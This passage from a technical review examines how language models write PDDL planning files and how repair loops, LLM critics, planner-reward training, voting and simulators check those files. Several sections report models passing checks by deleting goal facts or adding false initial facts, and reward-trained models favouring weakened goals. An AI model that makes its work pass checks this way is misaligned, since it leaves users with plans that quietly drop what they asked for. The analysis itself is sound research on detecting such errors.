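Experiments on clarifying questions also need realistic answers. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a simulated developer with access to the reference specification answers questions about specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Real people have no reference to consult, and they may misunderstand a question or not have decided what they want, so gains measured with a simulated developer may be smaller in practice.

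### Showing the person the goal or the plan

A system can also write the goal first and then ask the person to confirm it. This could catch errors even when the model hasn't flagged a problem. Most people can't read PDDL, so the system has to translate the goal back into plain language.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant with a component that translates users' requests into formulas. It turns "never bring kids shopping" into $\Box \neg \mathit{at}(\mathit{kid}, \mathit{store})$, meaning the child is never at the store, and adds a short plain-English description for the user interface. If no formula fits the request, it returns nothing.

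Fouilhé and colleagues tested the assistant with 131 people, who had to plan a family's afternoon. But they switched off the goal translator so that everyone would work on the same task. The study therefore doesn't show whether people notice a wrong goal when they read its description. The researchers suggest that a feedback loop for misunderstandings could be added.

The same model writes both the formula and the description, which is a weakness. If it gets the formula wrong, it may still write a description that matches the original request, and the person will confirm a goal that the planner never receives. A program that generates the description from the formula alone, with a fixed phrase for each predicate, would be safer. The description would sound stilted but match the file that the planner uses. AutoPlanBench's templates already turn PDDL facts into English this way.

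Other systems show the user a plan instead of a list of goal facts. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024) proposes an interface that shows a plan with a summary and lets the user type in changes. GPT-4 rewrites each comment as a constraint that names objects in the problem file, then translates the constraint into PDDL. People may find a plan easier to judge than a list of goal facts, and they can react to things they would not have thought to mention beforehand.

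However, an incomplete goal can still produce the plan that the person expects, as `(on b3 b2)` can in the three-block example, so they have no reason to object. A description of that goal would include only the requirement that b3 be on b2, and the person could notice that b1 and the table are missing.

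## Finding and repairing wrong files when there is no answer key

Reference problems exist only in benchmarks. A system working for a real user has to check its files using error messages, whether the planner finds a plan, and perhaps a language model's review. Many systems pass these results back to the model that wrote the file, which then revises it until the checks pass, but the file may still be wrong.

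### Two repairs that both satisfy the planner

Suppose a robot with two free grippers is in room1 with two balls, and a person asks it to bring both balls to room2. The model's file omits the position of the second ball (the objects and their type facts are left out here):

```
(:init (at-robby room1)
       (free gripper1) (free gripper2)
       (at ball1 room1))          ; (at ball2 room1) is missing
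(:goal (and (at ball1 room2)
            (at ball2 room2)))
```

The robot can pick up a ball only if the ball is in the same room, but this file doesn't place ball2 in any room. The goal fact `(at ball2 room2)` is therefore unreachable, and the planner finds no plan.

Adding `(at ball2 room1)` to the initial state fixes the mistake, and the planner returns five actions that deliver both balls. Deleting `(at ball2 room2)` from the goal also makes the file solvable, but the new three-action plan leaves ball2 behind. Each repair changes one fact, and both repaired files pass the parser, the conformance check, the planner and VAL. The wrong repair may even seem more natural, because the unreachable fact is in the goal, even though the mistake is in the initial state.

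The same difficulty arises in every STRIPS domain. Removing initial facts or adding goal facts never makes an unsolvable file solvable. So if the objects stay the same, every successful repair of an unsolvable file adds an initial fact or deletes a goal fact. If such a change is wrong, it leaves a false initial fact or a missing goal fact, the errors that a planner can't detect. A repair loop needs other evidence to tell whether the added fact is true or the deleted goal was a mistake.

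### A repair loop with a language-model critic

In the pipeline of Rosa and colleagues, that evidence comes from the person's description, which the model and the critic see at every attempt. The loop works like this:

1. The model writes a problem file from the description and the domain file.
2. The parser, the conformance checker, the planner and VAL test the file.
3. The critic compares the file with the description. It also sees the domain file and the results of the other checks. It accepts or rejects the file and lists any issues, with their location, their severity and a suggested repair.
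4. If any check fails, the model receives the task again together with its last file, the earlier attempts and the feedback.
5. The loop ends when a file passes every check, when the model returns the same file again, or after three attempts.

The repair prompt requires the model to make the smallest set of changes that satisfies the feedback. This protects the parts that are already correct, but it wouldn't help the model choose between the two repairs in the ball example. The model must also follow the description if the feedback contradicts it, and return a file that a planner can solve.

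GPT-4.1-mini was both the writer and the critic in the main experiments. The table shows the net change from its first files to its final ones. "Agreement" means semantic equivalence in the first four rows and structural match in the last four.

| Tasks | Worked example | Files | Change in files passing all checks | Change in agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | 60 | +10 (16.7 points) | +5 (8.3 points) |
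| Planetarium | yes | 60 | +4 (6.7) | +1 (1.7) |
| AutoPlanBench: Blocks World, Gripper, Floortile | no | 57 | +7 (12.3) | 0 |
| AutoPlanBench: Blocks World, Gripper, Floortile | yes | 56 | +5 (8.9) | 0 |
| AutoPlanBench: Depot, Logistics, Satellite | no | 60 | +1 (1.7) | −6 (−10.0) |
| AutoPlanBench: Depot, Logistics, Satellite | yes | 60 | 0 | −4 (−6.7) |
| PDDL 2.1 | no | 60 | +9 (15.0) | 0 |
| PDDL 2.1 | yes | 60 | +10 (16.7) | +2 (3.3) |

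In the first four rows, repair made 26 more files pass but only six more equivalent to the reference. The losses in Depot, Logistics and Satellite are harder to interpret, because a file can also lose its structural match when repair replaces one correct encoding with another.

The design itself produces some of the gap between the two columns. The loop stops as soon as a file passes, so the number of passing files can only rise, whereas agreement can rise or fall. Repeated attempts also give an unreliable critic more chances to accept a file. A critic that accepted half of all files at random would accept at least one of three attempts 87.5% of the time.

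The stronger models left less to repair in classical tasks, but the pattern was similar in PDDL 2.1. Without an example, repair raised the number of passing files from 52 to 59 for GPT-5.5 and from 50 to 56 for Opus 4.7. The number that matched the reference stayed at four for GPT-5.5 and rose from 14 to 15 for Opus 4.7.

### How reliable the critic is

Rosa and colleagues also used their manual audit of 24 files to test the critic's verdicts.

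| Critic's verdict | Faithful files | Unfaithful files |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic's verdict matched the human readers' on 13 of 24 files, or 54%. Accepting every file would have matched on 71%, because the readers judged 17 to be faithful. Of the files the critic accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 71% of the whole sample. A rejection was a poor reason to change a file, because two thirds of the rejected files were faithful.

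These results are no better than chance would produce. Accepting 12 of the 24 files at random would let through three or fewer of the seven unfaithful ones exactly half the time. But the sample is too small to show that the critic is useless. The 95% intervals for the share of faithful files are 47–91% among accepted files and 39–86% among rejected ones, which is compatible with either a very informative critic or an uninformative one.

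The audit shows that the critic accepts some unfaithful files and rejects some faithful ones, and that it is unlikely to agree with a human reader much more than 70% of the time. The even split between accepted and rejected files suggests the researchers chose the sample by the critic's verdict, so 71% isn't necessarily the share of faithful files in the full experiments.

In one of the false rejections, a Depot file had crate_0 on top of crate_2 and also listed crate_0 as clear. The critic called this a contradiction, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate. A hoist needs both facts to lift crate_0. If the model had deleted either fact in response, the file would have become unsolvable. Repairs like this could explain why structural match fell in Depot, Logistics and Satellite while the number of passing files hardly changed.

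The published rates contain evidence from a larger sample. In the four GPT-4.1-mini runs with an equivalence test, it is possible to work out how many solvable files the pipeline judged correctly, assuming that every file equivalent to the reference had a plan:

| Run | Wrong but solvable files accepted | Equivalent files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, no example | 14–18 of 23 | 0–4 of 16 |
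| Planetarium, with example | 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| AutoPlanBench, no example | 7 of 7 | 11 of 48 |
| AutoPlanBench, with example | 11 of 13 | 9 of 40 |

The critic must have made nearly all of these decisions, because few files failed any other check. It accepted about two thirds of the wrong files and rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. It was most useful on Planetarium with an example, where it rejected about half of the wrong files and few of the right ones. On AutoPlanBench without an example, it apparently rejected some right files and no wrong ones.

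The critic's prompt probably explains some of the false acceptances. Its default is to accept a file that passes all the automatic checks unless the critic can identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless repairs, but a solvable file with a weakened goal also passes all the checks. The default therefore favors accepting the files for which the critic's judgment matters most.

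### Training on the planner's feedback

A planner can also provide feedback during training. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models to write problem files for given domains. They generated about 460,000 solvable problem files, each paired with a description, in 13 domains, with up to 40 objects per task. As in AutoPlanBench, templates turned the facts of each file into English.

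They also describe a second stage of training on pairs of better and worse files. The better file is always the reference, and the worse one is a copy that a program has damaged. The researchers keep a damaged copy only if the planner can't solve it or finds a substantially worse plan. This selection probably leaves out many silent errors. Removing a goal fact, for example, usually leaves the plan the same length or makes it shorter, so the copy wouldn't count as worse. The published results don't show the effect of this stage separately.

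The trained model gets up to five rounds of repair when in use. The loop has no critic and stops once the planner finds a plan. One of the paper's examples is a Logistics file that lacks a connection between two places, so no truck can make the trip. The model adds the connection and the planner succeeds. This repair is right if the description mentions the connection, but if the two places aren't connected, the same edit adds a road that doesn't exist.

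The researchers tested each model on 1,000 tasks. The solve rate is the share of parseable files that have a plan. Overlap is the number of facts in both the file and the reference, divided by the number in either.

| Model | Solved, untrained (%) | Solved, fine-tuned (%) | Solved, with repair (%) | Overlap, fine-tuned (%) | Overlap, with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
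| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 29.2 | 31.5 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement in the first three models. Repair helped GPT-OSS most, but only offset the drop in solve rate that fine-tuning had caused. For Llama, about 69% of all files, counting those that don't parse, had a plan both before and after repair.

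Overlap compares a generated file with the reference, but it doesn't measure whether the file is correct. Two files with 20 facts each that differ in one fact have an overlap of 19/21, or 90%, even if that fact is the goal. The paper also reports that, for Llama with repair, the plan for the generated file resembles the plan for the reference 81.2% of the time. As the paper defines it, this figure shouldn't exceed 69%, the share of generated files that have a plan, unless the planner also failed on some references and the researchers counted two failures as agreement. The experiment shows that training produced more solvable files that were closer to the references, but not how many of them were faithful.

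Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, did measure faithfulness, counting a result as faithful if it was solvable and consistent with the reference task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write both the domain file and the problem file for tasks in Logistics, Gripper, Blocks World and a version of Blocks World with disguised names. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward, and the reward came from the planner.

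| Method | Solved (%) | Faithful (%) | Unfaithful share of solved files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing, as in LLM+P | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Repair with planner feedback, no training | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| Training that rewards only planner success | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Their full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Repair without training added 15.0 points to the solve rate and 10.4 to the faithful rate, so planner feedback can help a good deal even if it checks only solvability. When training rewarded planner success, the model solved more tasks than with direct writing but produced slightly fewer faithful files. The most common distortion was a weakened goal, which accounted for 38% of the unfaithful files. Repair and training may differ because a model repairing a file makes a few edits with the description in view, while training reinforces anything that gets a plan, including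 dropping a goal fact.

In the full method, the same model writes the files as an Actor, scores them as a Judge, and repairs them as an Editor. The low share of unfaithful files is surprising, because the Judge learns only to predict whether the planner will succeed and gets no labels for faithfulness. It still gave faithful files an average score of 0.76 and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48, perhaps because unfaithful files resemble files that fail.

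Zhang and colleagues prove that the Judge's scores track correctness if planner success and correctness seldom disagree, but that assumption is in doubt. Their results also seem to contradict each other. In the disguised Blocks World, 13% of the files produced without the Judge were faithful according to one table, while another table gives a success rate of zero for what appears to be the same set-up. The result for training on planner success alone fits the other evidence better than the result for the remedy does, and both need replication.

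### A critic that sees the plan but not the file

*PDDLCoder* describes a system of the same name that works like a coding assistant. In up to 50 steps, a language model creates and edits both the domain file and the problem file, choosing when to call a parser, a planner or a critic.

The critic reads the description, the names of the actions and their parameters, and the plan, but never the PDDL. Withholding the files is meant to keep the critic focused on whether the actions make sense. In one test domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs, the model often wrote rules that let the arm take a ring from underneath another. A planner accepts such a plan, but a critic considering how real rings behave can tell that it is impossible.

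The developers tested the system on 106 tasks in four domains, with the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash. They ran each plan in a simulator that had the correct rules and goal. The system had no access to this simulator while it worked, so the result is a real test of whether the plan does the task. The versions with fewer tools show how much each kind of feedback contributed:

| Tools | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
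|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| With syntax checks and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| With plan critic as well | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

With syntax checks and the planner, 14 more tasks ended with a plan, but only five of these plans worked. Adding the critic led to 22 more working plans and 19 fewer failing ones, but roughly doubled the amount of text the model wrote. Each version ran only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance. A few failures may also come from a separate step that translates plans into the simulator's format, which lost about 2% of correct plans in a test.

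The 89.6% success rate is a stricter measure than solvability, but it doesn't show that the files are faithful, since a file with an incomplete goal can still produce one working plan. The developers don't claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals.

It is also unclear how much the critic would help if the domain file were already correct. Most of its benefit came from the ring domain, where the domain file was missing a rule and working plans rose from 12 to 28 out of 30. In the ball example, the critic could detect that the plan never touches ball2. It would not detect a weakened goal if the plan happened to be right, and neither would a user who sees only the plan.

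How well the critic works also depends on the model. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed in the simulator, and the developers report that the model often overlooked problems in the plans. If the same model writes the file and reviews the plan, a misunderstood instruction can affect both the file and the review.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the same mistake

A check is most valuable if it is unlikely to repeat the generator's error. One candidate is the program suggested earlier, which lists the file's facts in fixed English phrases for the user to confirm. A language model could also compare this list with the original request. In the ball example, the list after the wrong repair would contain only one goal, that ball1 be in room2, so the missing ball would be easy to spot. A missing metric would also be visible if the program always included a line about what the plan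 should minimise.

The wording of the fixed phrases matters because "crate_0 is clear" invites the misreading in the Depot example, while "nothing is on top of crate_0" does not. The model that compares the two texts can repeat the generator's misunderstanding, although a program can't. If the model takes "bring the balls" to mean one ball, it will approve a list with one ball. Rosa and colleagues mention explaining the file back to the user only as future work, so they have no results on how many errors it would catch.

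Another approach is to generate several files and check whether they agree. In other tasks, choosing the most common answer is called *self-consistency*. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the idea is that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, while wrong ones tend to produce scattered errors. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) extends majority voting to structured models and notes that the usual version assumes a fixed set of possible answers.

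PDDL files don't come from a fixed set of answers, so a program would have to group the generated files by meaning before counting votes. Planetarium's equivalence test could do this in its three domains, because it can compare two generated files as easily as it compares a generated file with a reference.

Whether voting helps depends on how often the wrong files agree with each other. Suppose a model writes the correct file 40% of the time and generates five files independently. If every wrong file is different, the correct version wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. But if all the wrong files contain the same misreading, the correct version needs three of the five votes and wins only 32% of the time, less often than a single file would be correct.

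Voting can therefore remove random errors, such as a forgotten fact in a long list, but it reinforces errors a model makes consistently. Many of the errors reported in this literature are consistent ones, such as adding types to Blocks World or copying the pattern of the worked example. Using models from different developers might help, though similar training data may lead them to make the same errors. Disagreement between outputs is useful even without a vote, because it can indicate when the system should ask the user.

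A simulator provides evidence that doesn't come from a language model. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write several candidate problem files and then improve the domain file step by step. They gave it the list of objects and the action names, and let it test whether actions were possible in the real environment.

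One method tries random sequences of actions in both the generated files and the environment. If a sequence is possible in one but fails in the other, the files are wrong somewhere. The files are scored by how often the two agree. This score rises gradually as the files improve, so it is useful even before the planner can find a plan. With this feedback, the system solved 66% of tasks in ten domains, compared with 34% for files written in a single attempt.

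Mahdavi and colleagues used the feedback mainly to correct the domain file, but it could also reveal errors in the initial state. In the ball example, the robot can pick up ball2 in the simulator but not under the problem file. This mismatch points to the missing fact and the right repair. A gripper wrongly listed as free would cause a similar mismatch.

Random actions do not test the goal, however. If the model has deleted `(at ball2 room2)` from the goal, the actions its files allow are still possible in the simulator, so the comparison finds no discrepancy. Mahdavi and colleagues distinguish between checking that a plan can be carried out and checking that it also achieves the goal, and they assume that the environment can do both. That is realistic for a puzzle or a game with a built-in objective. A household robot's simulator can predict where the balls will end up, but it can check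 whether they should be there only if somebody has already given it a correct goal.
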